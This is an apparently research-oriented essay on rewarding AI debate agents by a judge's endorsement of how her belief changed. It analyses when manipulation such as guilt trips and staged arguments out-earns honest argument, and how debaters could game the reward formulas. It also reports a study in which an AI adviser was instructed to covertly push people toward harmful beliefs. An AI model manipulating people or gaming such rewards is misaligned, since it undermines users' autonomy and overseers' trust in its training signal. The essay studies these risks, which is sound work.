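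The opposite can also happen. Suppose the debater cites a study of pain in octopuses, describes it fairly and mentions its weaknesses. Ruth moves to 0.70. She then learns from the disclosure that the journal withdrew the study that morning because of a data error. She has no complaint about how the debater treated her, and would approve of a debater doing the same tomorrow. She still goes back to 0.45, because most of her reason for moving is gone.

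So approval is evidence of how the debater behaved towards Ruth, while survival is evidence of whether she still has reasons for her new view. Using survival alone would penalize the debater for the journal's mistake and reward a schoolmasterly bully whose facts were right. Using approval alone would give full reward for a belief that Ruth no longer holds. Neither result refutes Christman or Williams, since Christman was defining autonomy and Williams was explaining how people could discover that they live under an unjust system.

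Philosophers have raised several objections to judging attitudes by endorsement or by origin. A definition of autonomy has to give the right answer in every imaginable case, including ones involving brain surgery, but a reward can get some imaginary cases wrong as long as debaters, who have only text to work with, can't exploit them.

### Who endorses the endorsement?

If Ruth's approval makes a belief her own, one can ask whether the approval is her own, and then whether she approves of approving, and so on without end. Frankfurt saw this problem and answered that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a "decisive" commitment here only means refusing to continue the series, which is arbitrary. Peeters opens a discussion in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* with Watson's passage.

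Frankfurt later agreed that the idea had been "terribly obscure". In his revised account, which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarises, a person need only be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level, and the series ends there. Peeters accepts that this solves the regress but doesn't think it adequately explains what makes someone a person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's subject had by then shifted from freedom to something closer to psychic health. Being at peace with one's desires may well be healthy, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a person whom a manipulator has completely won over is also at peace with her desires.

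That suggests a more troubling version of the regress, which stops at an attitude that somebody else planted. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those too. He proposes instead that the person's values must have a history free of coercion and manipulation. Gerald Dworkin had tried something similar by requiring "procedural independence", which rules out influences that make a person's identification with her own values alien to her. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people meet Dworkin's conditions but are clearly not autonomous. Both proposals also depend on already knowing which influences are manipulative or alienating, so they offer little help to someone who hoped to use endorsement to find out.

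Most of this matters less than it seems when endorsement is used as a reward. An examiner's standards also come from outside influences, which is acceptable as long as the candidates didn't supply them. Ruth learned what she regards as fair argument from parents, teachers and years of disagreeing with people, and perhaps from some indoctrination. Even if her approval is therefore not fully autonomous, the debater didn't shape her standards, so she can still use them to judge against it. The regress is a real difficulty only if the debater can change the standards by which she judges it.

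### The professor who approves of everything

Alfred Mele's best-known example involves such a change. Ann is a philosopher who works extraordinarily hard because she values doing so. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares about many other things. The dean wants Beth to work more and hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her new values.

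On Frankfurt's account, the two women are alike, because only their present desires count. Yet most people think that Ann's way of life is her own and that Beth's is not, or not yet. The women differ only in how they got there, which is a strong argument for considering history. But the answer can depend on whether we ask the earlier Beth or the new one. The earlier Beth would surely have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them, so Christman's 1991 conditions give the intuitive answer. The new Beth may hear the whole story and be glad that it happened. If so, his later condition doesn't obviously give that answer unless we add that the brainwashing has damaged her ability to reflect.

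Mele's example is far more extreme than anything in the octopus debate. In the literature on free will, "global" manipulation reprograms most of a person's mind by extraordinary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation and notes that few people have explored how the two are related. A debate on one question leaves nearly all of Ruth's values unchanged, so if the debater tricks her, she can still object on the basis of those values.

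The example becomes more realistic if Ruth judges hundreds of debates. Each might make her more tolerant of emotional pressure, or less confident in her own judgement, by too little for her to notice. Eventually she might sincerely approve of methods that would have appalled her when she started. This could happen without the debaters planning it, if the reward favoured whatever shifted her standards.

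The earlier Beth is the better witness, so researchers could ask Ruth, before she judges anything, which methods she would object to, and then compare her later endorsements with that list. This would catch some of the drift, but it would also count some real improvements as drift, because a judge who has thought about many arguments may have good reasons to change her mind about what is fair.

### Bad origins and true beliefs

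The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Jon Elster, in another chapter of Eagleton's reader, gives the example of a man who believes he is about to get a promotion because he wants it to be true, but who also has very good evidence for it. His belief may be entirely reasonable despite its bad origin.

Some critical theorists make claims that seem open to this objection. *Theories of Ideology* describes genetic critiques as holding that understanding how an ideology arose and spread gives people conclusive reasons to reject it. Williams is more careful. He accepts that a belief is not discredited just because somebody, or even somebody's power, caused it. Learning about its origin removes one reason for holding it, the authority of whoever taught it, and this undermines the belief only if there was no other reason. Elster's man, for example,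 can notice his wishful thinking and still expect his promotion if the evidence supports it.

Someone also has to show what caused the belief. Williams warns that it isn't enough to show that a belief benefits the powerful, and Elster, who is more sceptical, says that even a systematic correlation between the belief and that benefit would not explain why people hold it. Likewise, the debater gained 0.30 when Ruth changed her mind, but it would have gained as much by persuading her with a sound argument, so its reward is not evidence that it tricked her.

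The genetic fallacy has little force as an objection to withholding a reward. A court can exclude a confession police obtained by threats without deciding that it was false. Researchers can likewise refuse to reward a method they don't want debaters to learn, even if it happened to lead Ruth to the right view of octopuses.

But Ruth can commit the fallacy herself. Suppose she discovers that the debater timed its image so that nobody could answer it. She feels foolish and goes back to 0.40, although the description was accurate and she had other reasons to move. If the reward depends on whether her new belief survives the discovery, her overreaction will be used in training as evidence about the argument. The objection therefore applies mainly to treating survival as a measure of how good her reasons were, and hardly at all to asking whether she approves of the method.

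### Genealogical anxiety

People can also doubt a belief because of its origins even when nobody manipulated them into it. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, calls this genealogical anxiety, the fear that the contingent origins of a belief or value, once revealed, will somehow discredit it. Her leading example is Nietzsche's history of morality, which traces modern moral values to a bloody struggle between historical forces. Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche meant to give his readers a reason to abandon their morality or only to loosen its hold on them.

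If Ruth learns from a disclosure that the debater invented a consensus, she loses a reason for her belief. She might instead learn that she would have ended at 0.50 if the two debaters had spoken in the other order. That is unsettling, but it is much less clear what it gives her reason to believe. Srinivasan notes that many people who write critical histories are less interested in showing that an origin was bad than in showing that things could have gone differently. Almost any belief could have turned out differently, including one that Ruth formed by following a good argument, because she might never have heard the argument.

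Some histories of a belief or value reassure the people who hold it. In her 2025 foreword to Williams's book, Miranda Fricker stresses that he wanted to tell such a history of truthfulness, so that readers could see where the value came from "without at the same time losing our hold on it". In a separate essay, which Srinivasan discusses, Williams wrote that history vindicates an outlook only if both the people who held the earlier outlook and those who hold the later one have reason to see the change as an improvement. He thought that modern science meets this standard, since even a follower of Newton would have had reason to welcome Einstein. He thought that liberal morality does not meet it, and that liberal ideas can be seen "as having won, but not necessarily as having won an argument", because the defenders of the old European monarchies shared no aim with the liberals that could have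 settled their dispute.

Srinivasan thinks Williams compared science and liberalism unfairly. He compared science with its close ancestors, ignoring the religious outlooks whose believers would have had no reason to accept it, but compared liberalism with its most distant rivals. Liberalism also has close ancestors, such as an older liberalism that approved of empire, whose supporters had reason to accept the change. In her reading, his stricter standard for ethics would mean that a person who recognises how contingent her outlook is can't even claim to know that genocide is wrong.

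Her criticism helps anyone who wants to apply Williams's standard to a debate, because Ruth is much the same person at 0.40 as at 0.70. If the debater showed her that her view of octopuses didn't fit her view of pigs, then the earlier Ruth had reason, by her own standards, to welcome the change, whereas the earlier Beth had no such reason to welcome the brainwashers. Requiring such a reason in every case would still be too strict, because a person who comes to care about something new may have had nothing in her earlier outlook that supported it. Some of the moral changes people are proudest of may have happened this way.

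Ruth's starting point of 0.40 may come from what her family ate, or from never having seen a live octopus. The disclosure covers only the debate, so she examines what changed her view but not what formed it. A debater arguing against a common prejudice therefore faces a harder test than one defending it. Christman and Williams did not face this problem because neither was measuring a change from a starting point.

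One could reply that only the debater's influence was deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man on a packed subway train who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse him. Likewise, Ruth's exposure to accidental influences doesn't give a debater permission to add a calculated one. This is a good reason to hold the debater to a stricter standard than her upbringing, but it doesn't support her original view. If she falls back to 0.40 after the disclosure, she is returning to a view shaped by influences that nobody has disclosed to her.

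## The reward rule, step by step

Researchers can train a debater on Ruth's approval, or on how much of her new view survives, only after turning both into numbers. Nobody has published the proposal as an algorithm. The steps and formulas below are a reconstruction from the basic idea, and someone else could reasonably fill in the details differently. For the debater arguing that farming octopuses is wrong, one round would go like this:

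1. Ruth states her credence before the debate, p0.
2. The two debaters take turns arguing in front of her.
3. She states her credence again, p1.
4. She reads the disclosure, which explains how the debate changed her belief.
5. She says how far she endorses the way it changed, as a number e from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and states her credence a third time, p2.
6. The debater receives a reward calculated from these numbers, and its opponent receives the same amount with the sign reversed.

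The last step keeps the zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues, but the debaters now compete for changes of belief that Ruth approves of rather than for her verdict.

### Three ways to calculate the reward

Plain persuasion would earn the debater p1 − p0, whatever Ruth thought of its methods. Her later answers can correct this figure in at least three ways:

- The gated reward is e × (p1 − p0), the whole change multiplied by her endorsement of how it came about.
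- The survival reward is p2 − p0, the change that remains after disclosure.
- The passage-weighted reward takes the change due to each passage of the debate, multiplies it by her endorsement of that passage, and adds up the results.

Suppose the debater uses two passages that together raise Ruth's credence from 0.40 to 0.70. The argument that she can't object to how farms treat pigs and then exempt octopuses adds 0.12, and a guilt trip adds 0.18. After reading the disclosure, she fully endorses being moved by the argument, doesn't endorse being moved by the guilt trip at all, and puts her credence at 0.55.

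Plain persuasion would earn 0.30. The survival reward is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and the passage-weighted reward is (1 × 0.12) + (0 × 0.18) = 0.12. The last two differ because the shame still affects Ruth a little. If the argument still accounts for 0.12 of her change, the guilt trip she has disowned accounts for the other 0.03.

The gated reward depends on how she sums up a debate she only partly approves of. If she has to answer yes or no, the debater gets either 0.30 or nothing. If she can answer in between, the consistent answer is 0.4, because the argument produced 40% of the change. The gated reward would then also be 0.12. The two rules always agree when her overall endorsement is the average of her endorsements of the passages, weighted by how much each one moved her. Few people are likely to calculate that average in their heads.

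This matters because a debater can combine a trick with a good argument. The argument alone would have earned 0.12. Under the gated rule, adding the guilt trip increases the reward as long as Ruth's overall endorsement stays above 0.4. A judge who found the debate "mostly fair" might well say 0.6, for a reward of 0.18. Under the survival rule, the guilt trip adds 0.03. Only the passage-weighted rule gives no extra reward for it.

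The gated rule also fails when the debaters' effects cancel out. Suppose a sound argument raises Ruth's credence from 0.40 to 0.60, and the opponent then shames her about fishermen's livelihoods until it falls back to 0.40. The net change is zero, so the gated reward is zero whatever she thinks of the shaming. The passage-weighted rule gives the honest debater 0.20, because it counts the argument and excludes the shaming.

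Researchers would need to ask Ruth whether she approves of whatever moved her in the direction she went. If they ask about the debate as a whole, a losing debater can limit its losses by behaving so badly that she says no.

### Four possible outcomes

Ruth can endorse a change or not, and the change can survive or not. The table gives one example of each combination. In each example, a single passage causes her entire move from 0.40 to 0.70, so the passage-weighted reward equals the gated one.

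| Ruth's response | Example | p2 | Gated reward | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it, and it survives | A sound argument | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Endorses it, but it doesn't survive | A fairly described study that turns out to have been withdrawn | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't endorse it, but it survives | A guilt trip she can't shake off | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Doesn't endorse it, and it doesn't survive | An invented consensus of philosophers | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

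Switching rules doesn't change the reward for the sound argument or the invented consensus, so the choice of rule depends on the withdrawn study and the guilt trip. Rewarding the guilt trip seems the worse mistake, since Ruth had no complaint about how the debater handled the study.

A reward of e × (p2 − p0) would require both approval and survival. It gives 0.30, 0.05, 0 and 0 for the four cases in the table, which looks right. But in the mixed debate, with an overall endorsement of 0.4, it gives 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, half of what the argument alone contributed. This is because Ruth already discounted the guilt trip when she restated her credence, and the formula discounts it again. Using the smaller of the passage-weighted and survival rewards avoids this. It gives 0.12 for the mixed debate and the same figures as before for the four cases.

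### The difficulty of scoring each passage

The passage-weighted rule is the most attractive of the three, but it requires measuring how much each passage moved Ruth. The obvious method is to ask for her credence after every passage and record the differences, which always add up to the total. But the size of each difference will depend on the order of the passages. If the guilt trip comes first and leaves her anxious to prove that she is decent, she may accept the argument about pigs more readily, and the method will attribute that effect of the guilt trip to the argument.

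Questioning Ruth frequently may also change her answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form a preference when asked for it, influenced by how the question is framed, and concludes that eliciting preferences is a way of intervening in them. Instead of questioning Ruth repeatedly, researchers could show similar judges the same debate with one passage removed. This requires many more judges, and the effects of individual passages need not add up to the debate's total effect, because some passages only have an effect in combination.

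A cleverer debater could exploit the way the reward is added up. Suppose it opens with a deliberately weak argument that lowers Ruth's credence from 0.40 to 0.30, then corrects itself with a good argument that brings her back to 0.40. On reflection, she doesn't endorse having let one bad argument put her off, so the drop doesn't count, but she endorses the recovery. The debater earns 0.10 for leaving her where she began. Capping the reward at the change that remains at the end would prevent this, because that change is zero.

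All three rules give the debater no feedback on a passage that didn't move the judge. If Ruth already knew the best argument about octopus pain, the debater gets no reward for stating it well. If she catches the debater in a lie about feed prices that made no difference to her moral view, she can refuse to endorse it, but the formula multiplies her endorsement by a shift of zero, so the debater loses nothing. To discourage such lies, researchers would need to add a fixed penalty to the formula. Ruth could also penalize the debater herself by reporting a lower credence than she has, but then p2 would no longer measure what she believes.

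### When manipulation still pays

An endorsement reward doesn't need judges who spot every trick. It only has to make manipulation less profitable than honest argument. Suppose Ruth and many judges like her answer the endorsement question yes or no, and researchers pay the gated reward. Manipulation changes a judge's credence by an average of Dm, and judges endorse a fraction m of those changes. Honest argument changes it by an average of Dh, and judges endorse a fraction h. If judges are no likelier to endorse large changes than small ones, the average rewards are m × Dm and h × Dh. Manipulation therefore pays better when

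m × Dm > h × Dh, or equivalently, m > h × Dh / Dm.

In an invented example, honest argument moves judges by 8 percentage points and manipulation moves them by 15. A reward for persuasion alone would give manipulation nearly twice as much as honest argument. Under the gated reward, honest argument earns 6.4 points on average if judges endorse it 80% of the time. Manipulation earns 15m, where m is the fraction of the time judges endorse it, so it earns more than honest argument only when m is above about 0.43. Honest argument is therefore still the better strategy if judges endorse two manipulations in five.

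The threshold falls as manipulation becomes more powerful. If manipulation moved judges by 30 points, they would need to endorse it only about 21% of the time for it to be worthwhile for the debater. If it moved them by 6 points, it would never be worthwhile, even if every judge endorsed it. Researchers therefore can't establish permanently that judges are good enough, because a rate of endorsement that is harmless with today's debater may be too high with one that manipulates more effectively.

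The condition also determines how much of the manipulation the disclosure must reveal. Assume that judges always disown manipulation when the disclosure reveals it, and otherwise endorse it as often as honest argument, 80% of the time. If the disclosure reveals a fraction d of the manipulation, then m = 0.8 × (1 − d), which falls below the threshold once d exceeds about 0.47. If judges still endorse a quarter of the manipulation they are told about, the disclosure has to reveal about 68% of it. Experiments would have to measure how often people endorse manipulation once they know about it.

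Researchers could raise the threshold by subtracting the change from the debater's score when judges disown it, instead of awarding zero points. Honest argument would then earn (0.8 × 8) − (0.2 × 8) = 4.8 points on average, and judges would have to endorse manipulation 66% of the time for it to score as much. But a debater would lose points on average by making any argument that judges disown more often than they endorse, which may well include some uncomfortable but sound arguments.

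The most doubtful assumption is that endorsement doesn't depend on the size of the change. A successful guilt trip is more likely to be endorsed than a clumsy one. If half of the manipulative attempts move judges by 25 points and the other half by 5, the average is still 15. But if judges endorse only some of the large changes, manipulation breaks even when they endorse about 26% of all attempts, instead of 43%. Researchers who multiplied the average change by the average endorsement rate would therefore underestimate the reward for manipulation and could wrongly conclude that it was below break-even. They should average the actual rewards instead.

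The same condition holds for the survival reward if the endorsement rates are replaced with the share of the change that survives disclosure. A guilt trip whose full effect survives disclosure would then get a higher reward than any honest argument that moves judges less.

### Whose approval should count?

So far, Ruth has answered after hearing the debate and reading the disclosure. The test could instead use the standards she held beforehand, or ask someone else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares the consequences of such choices mathematically. It describes a person by a cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and a reward function, which gives her evaluation of an AI system's actions in that state. The system's actions can change her state, and with it her evaluation of those actions.

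In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob currently wants the system never to do this, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system always to do it. No course of action is best by both standards, so they call such cases normatively ambiguous. They also point out that the same numbers fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. So even a complete record of Ruth's credences and ratings might not show whether she had been manipulated, and whoever designs the reward has to decide which of her answers should count.

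They compare eight possible objectives for the system. They weren't writing about debate and don't make the connection, but three of the objectives roughly match the three candidates for judging Ruth's debate.

The Ruth who answers after the debate corresponds to their "final reward". The reason to use it is that people often understand an experience better in retrospect. The danger is that the system can earn a good evaluation by changing the evaluator. Bob the believer approves of having been converted, so a system trained on his final view should learn to convert him, even if it is allowed only one action. They think the standard way of training language models on people's ratings resembles this objective, which could help explain why such models flatter the people rating them. Disclosure gives Ruth an advantage over Bob, because she learns things the debater would rather hide. But disclosure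 only informs her, and if the debate has changed what she considers fair, knowing this may not change it back.

Rewarding the debater by Ruth's standards from before the debate corresponds to "initial reward", which prevents the debater from gaining by softening those standards. But it can lock in a bad starting point. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie begins using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. A system trained on his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even though he was bound to question them later. Ruth might likewise start out believing that any appeal to feeling is cheating, and learn from an accurate description of a captive octopus that this was too simple. Under her old standard, the debater would get no reward for teaching her this.

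Earlier approval doesn't guarantee later approval either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial wish would push him into that life and keep him there. A judge could ask for a ruthless debate and find halfway through that she can no longer think clearly.

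Having an outsider judge corresponds to "privileged reward", which evaluates everything by one standard that the designers consider correct. A panel that never heard the debate hasn't been worn down by it, and Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with using its standards if they are good. But choosing the standards is the original problem, because people's views on octopuses affect what they consider a fair description of an octopus.

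*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, instead of anybody's preferences at a particular moment. For a debater, these could be rules of conduct that both sides of the octopus dispute accept, such as not inventing studies and not shaming the judge. The panel of outsiders would then have the more modest job of checking only whether a debater had kept the rules. This probably works well for invented studies, but it works less well for the vivid description, because the two sides are likely to disagree about how vivid is too vivid.

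Nora Ammann calls the underlying difficulty the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate. The last of their eight objectives is an attempt to avoid specifying this. It allows the system to do only what every possible version of the person considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. For a debate, researchers could approximate this by requiring approval from both the earlier Ruth and the later one. The debater couldn't gain by corrupting the later Ruth, since the earlier one would still object. But this rule is excessively cautious. In several of their examples, including Bob's, the system may only do nothing, and a debater might never be rewarded for changing a judge's standards, however much they needed changing.

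All eight objectives leave out a person's judgment of how their mind was changed, which the endorsement question includes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person in their model can't directly evaluate the step from one cognitive state to another, and say that adding this might capture legitimacy and autonomy more clearly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, make the distinction this requires between meta-preferences, which are about which preferences one has, like Frankfurt's second-order desires, and preference-change preferences, which are about how those preferences come about. A person can be glad to have lost a prejudice and still object to the subliminal messages that removed it.

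Ruth's endorsement e should express a preference about how beliefs change, but a carelessly worded question would collect a meta-preference instead. For example, "Are you happy with how your view developed?" invites her to say whether she likes her new view. "Would you accept this method from a debater arguing the other side?" is closer to what the reward should measure. It also partly avoids having to choose between the earlier and later Ruth, who disagree about octopuses but may well agree about shaming people.

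Franklin and colleagues add a warning about defining an ideal judge as someone with full information, plenty of time and no pressure on her. Those conditions are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, and some people feel their truest preferences emerge in more emotional moments. Asking Ruth to answer calmly the next day may remove the debater's influence, but it also favours calm people's idea of good judgement.

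The later Ruth seems the best person to ask, because only she knows what the debate was like and has read the disclosure. Her earlier standards are most useful for limiting the reward when the debater may have changed what she considers acceptable.

### Paying for changes of mind without asking for approval

The idea of paying for belief change is older than AI debate. *How to buy a truth from a liar*, by Katja Grace, concerns an informant who has a lot of evidence and whom you don't trust to show you all of it. You can check that each item is real, but the informant could select items that support either conclusion. Grace's solution is to pay the informant every time you change your mind within a set period. The informant can then earn more by revealing any evidence that would change your mind again, so you should end up with the conclusion that all the evidence supports.

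The post says that this seems to work even for "ought questions", and that the informant doesn't need to share your values or even understand them. This is nearly the octopus debate, with one debater instead of two. But the scheme depends on checkable evidence. Ruth can check whether a study exists, but she has no comparable way to check a guilt trip, which is neither genuine nor forged, so her endorsement has to take the place of verification.

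Evan Hubinger adapted a similar idea for training AI systems in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model looks for the argument that would change this prediction most, and the first model then revises its prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The researchers then discard the second model and keep the first, which should by then predict what the person would think after hearing everything relevant. Hubinger compares the prediction to the price in a market that traders can manipulate. If the price stays steady even though traders could profit by moving it, it must already account for all the manipulation they can do.

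In his analogy, the manipulations stand for arguments. On moral questions, those arguments can be literal manipulation, because the model earns as much for a guilt trip that would move Ruth as for a reason that would. *AI safety via market making* acknowledges that training might settle on false arguments because people find them more convincing than true ones. It suggests that letting models question earlier versions of each other might expose lies, but this can't expose a tactic that involves no lie.

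Hubinger found his scheme similar to Grace's. He reports that Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, had rejected hers because an informant who plans ahead would reveal evidence in tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger's remedy is to train the arguing model to optimize only for the next step, so that it produces everything useful at once. Rewards based on Ruth's credence before and after a whole debate avoid this problem, since many small steps in one direction add up to the same total as one large step. The passage-weighted reward is more vulnerable because a debater could break a guilt trip into a dozen remarks, each too mild for Ruth to object to.

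A comment on the post raises a difficulty that also applies to the endorsement reward. In ordinary debate the judge has to recognise which of two arguments is better, whereas in market making she has to reach the right conclusion herself from the arguments she has seen. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and each argument can add only two of them. Debaters can keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, so doubling its length adds only about one step. In market making, doubling the length doubles the number of arguments the judge must read. In the terms of Irving and colleagues' theorem, this reduces the method's reach from PSPACE to NP. Rewarding changes in Ruth's credence also requires her to reach the right conclusion herself, so an endorsement reward may lose some of debate's advantage on very complicated questions. Octopus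 farming probably isn't complicated in that way, but a moral question that depended on a long economic forecast could be.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) explores market making for groups of language models, partly because debate depends on human judges who can't keep up with superhuman reasoning. The endorsement reward requires even more from human judges than ordinary debate does. A model that learned to predict p2 and e could reduce this work, since researchers would need to consult real judges only for a sample of debates. But the debaters would then have an incentive to find arguments that the model wrongly predicts Ruth will endorse.

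### Limiting the influence itself

Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive to manipulate people without asking them to approve of anything. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts with "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are easy to harm deliberately and hard to specify a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example. A news recommender might increase its reward by changing those beliefs, even if its designers left beliefs out of the reward.

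They propose rewarding the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. They calculate the reward as if the person's beliefs had developed as they would under some default action, while the system's actual action had all its other effects. The system then gains nothing by changing the beliefs. It may still change them by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues also note that experiments can't measure the required quantity, except for effects within a single step, so the designers need a causal model they trust.

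If we treat Ruth's belief about octopuses as the delicate part, the method defeats the purpose of the debate. The calculation would replace her credence after any argument with the credence she would have had without it, so every debater would receive a reward of zero. We want to block only some routes to her belief. The passage-weighted reward tries to do this by letting Ruth say which routes are acceptable, though it uses her report instead of a causal model.

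Her standards of fair argument are a better candidate for the delicate part. Researchers would reward a debater for changing her mind about octopuses, but calculate her endorsement using the standards she would have had without the debate. They can't observe those standards directly, but they could estimate them from judges who read the disclosure without seeing the debate. This would remove the debater's reason to weaken Ruth's standards while still letting it persuade her.

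Kanwal and Tran instead limit the amount of influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under an AI system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Their "bounded influence" constraint keeps the sum of the distances between the two over time within a budget, and the distance at each step below a maximum. They intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far the person's preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, not how quickly they got there.

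A maximum distance of 0.10 for Ruth's credence would forbid moving her from 0.40 to 0.70 by any method. A sound argument and a guilt trip use up the same allowance if they move her equally far. Because the total counts the distance again at every step, a good argument that changes her mind for years uses up more than a trick that wears off within days. The constraint has one clear advantage over asking for approval, because a debater can't get around it by making the judge like how her mind was changed.

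Kanwal and Tran's separate constraint for approval, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back. They judge this from her preferences at the end of the period, so by itself it has the same weakness as asking Bob after he has become a believer. Using both constraints makes more sense than using either alone, since limiting how far a system can move people also limits how much it can change the standards they look back with. They leave open the baseline, the way of measuring distance and the size of the budget, and say these choices involve value judgements. For debate, it would probably be better to limit changes to Ruth's standards than to her view of octopuses, because a debate should be able to change that view a great deal.

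A speaker can also apply the endorsement test before influencing anyone, by predicting how the other person would react. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a constitution describing how it wants them to behave, and it treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Making such a prediction takes little effort and can stop a guilt trip before Ruth reads it. But a debater that has learned which tricks people forgive can comfortably disclose them, and a debater that predicts badly will approve tactics that Ruth would reject. Researchers could check the predictions by asking debaters to forecast e for each passage and comparing the forecasts with judges' answers after disclosure.

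## Telling the judge how the change was produced

The break-even calculations represented the disclosure by a single number, the fraction of the manipulation that it reveals. In practice, someone has to write the disclosure. Ruth relies on that author to explain why her credence went from 0.40 to 0.70, but the author may not know the reason and may benefit from giving her a wrong one.

### Four possible authors

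The opposing debater can tell Ruth some of how her mind was changed, since it has spent the whole debate searching the other side's statements for faults. It can point out the timing of the distressing image, and the missing study if it knows of one. But it has only the text of the debate to go on, so it has to guess what the persuading debater intended. It also has a strong reason to exaggerate, because the game is zero-sum and it will earn more by calling the sound argument about pigs a trick as well, provided Ruth believes it.

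The persuading debater may know more, including which facts it considered and left out. But it gets a higher reward when Ruth approves, so it has an incentive to withhold what it knows. Its best strategy would be to confess to something trivial and describe the guilt trip as an appeal to her conscience. Its account could be wrong even if it had nothing to gain, because a language model explains its earlier output by generating new text, which need not accurately describe how it produced that output.

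Researchers could instead ask a third model that isn't rewarded for either outcome. It would also have to work from the text, and it could still be biased. If it tends to mistake emotional language for manipulation, it will object more often to a debater who describes caged octopuses than to one who quotes export figures.

The remaining option is for researchers to require the debater to write a plan before each statement and to show Ruth the plans afterwards. A line about keeping the image for the end would show that the timing was deliberate, which nobody could establish from the transcript. The debater has no reason to falsify its plans as long as they don't affect its reward, but once Ruth's approval depends on them, training will favour plans that sound innocent. A plan also shows only what the debater was trying to do, not whether it had any effect on her.

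### The DISARM experiment

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record of this kind could protect people from a manipulative AI adviser. Their 488 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how true they thought eight statements were and how confident they felt. Each then chose a topic they had rated low and exchanged at least seven messages about it with an AI agent. The researchers had instructed the agent to steer people towards a harmful belief on that topic without revealing that it had an agenda. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it would nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

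Before each reply, the agent planned which tactic it would use, if any, from a list of 17 that included flattery and false scarcity. For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM turned these plans into disclosures. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a tactic. Clicking a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve, and explained how it might be influencing the reader. The other 250 participants talked to the same agent without disclosures.

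People who saw the disclosures moved an average of 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people who saw none. Confidence in what people ended up believing rose by about 11 points in both groups. The disclosure group trusted the agent's intentions much less and rated its advice as more biased, at 5.55 on a seven-point scale against 4.30.

The researchers then told everybody that the agent had been manipulating them, and what it had been trying to achieve. Both groups rated its advice lower than before. People learning this for the first time lowered their ratings more on three of the five questions, but they still rated the advice higher on all five than people who had seen disclosures during the conversation. This is a bad sign for a proposal in which Ruth learns everything at the end, although the disclosure group had also seen far more detail. Smith and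 colleagues didn't measure the belief itself again after the debrief, only ratings of the advice, so we don't know how much of the 15.3 points would have remained.

They also classified all 1,927 messages that the disclosure group sent. About 40% offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. People disputed the agent's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. If Ruth behaves similarly, a disclosure will mainly lead her to reconsider the arguments. Disclosure therefore suits the survival measure, which depends on how good she now thinks her reasons are, better than a question about the debater's methods.

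DISARM could name the tactics only because it had the agent's plans. The researchers also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A classifier based on a language model hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11), and they dropped the approach. A better model might do better, but that would be hard to prove when the people checking it agree only moderately with each other. This counts against having either the third model or the opposing debater write the labels. In Smith and colleagues' 12 interviews during the interface's design, nobody rejected a label outright, but people may well accept any label that sounds plausible.

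A more serious gap in the study is that both groups talked to a manipulative agent, so it can't show whether disclosure would also weaken good persuasion. The disclosure group rated the agent worse on everything, including how capable it was. Perhaps they recognized its individual tactics, or perhaps the warning made them stop listening, in which case it would have hurt an honest agent just as much.

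The case for the reward depends on which of these happened. In the earlier example, honest argument moves judges by 8 points and manipulation moves them by 15. If disclosure leaves 3.3 points of the manipulation, as it did here, honest argument earns more under the survival reward only if more than 41% of its effect survives. If disclosure reduced both effects by 78%, manipulation would still earn nearly twice as much, as it does without disclosure. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with an honest agent and a manipulative one each tested with and without disclosures.

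### Naming a tactic and showing that it worked

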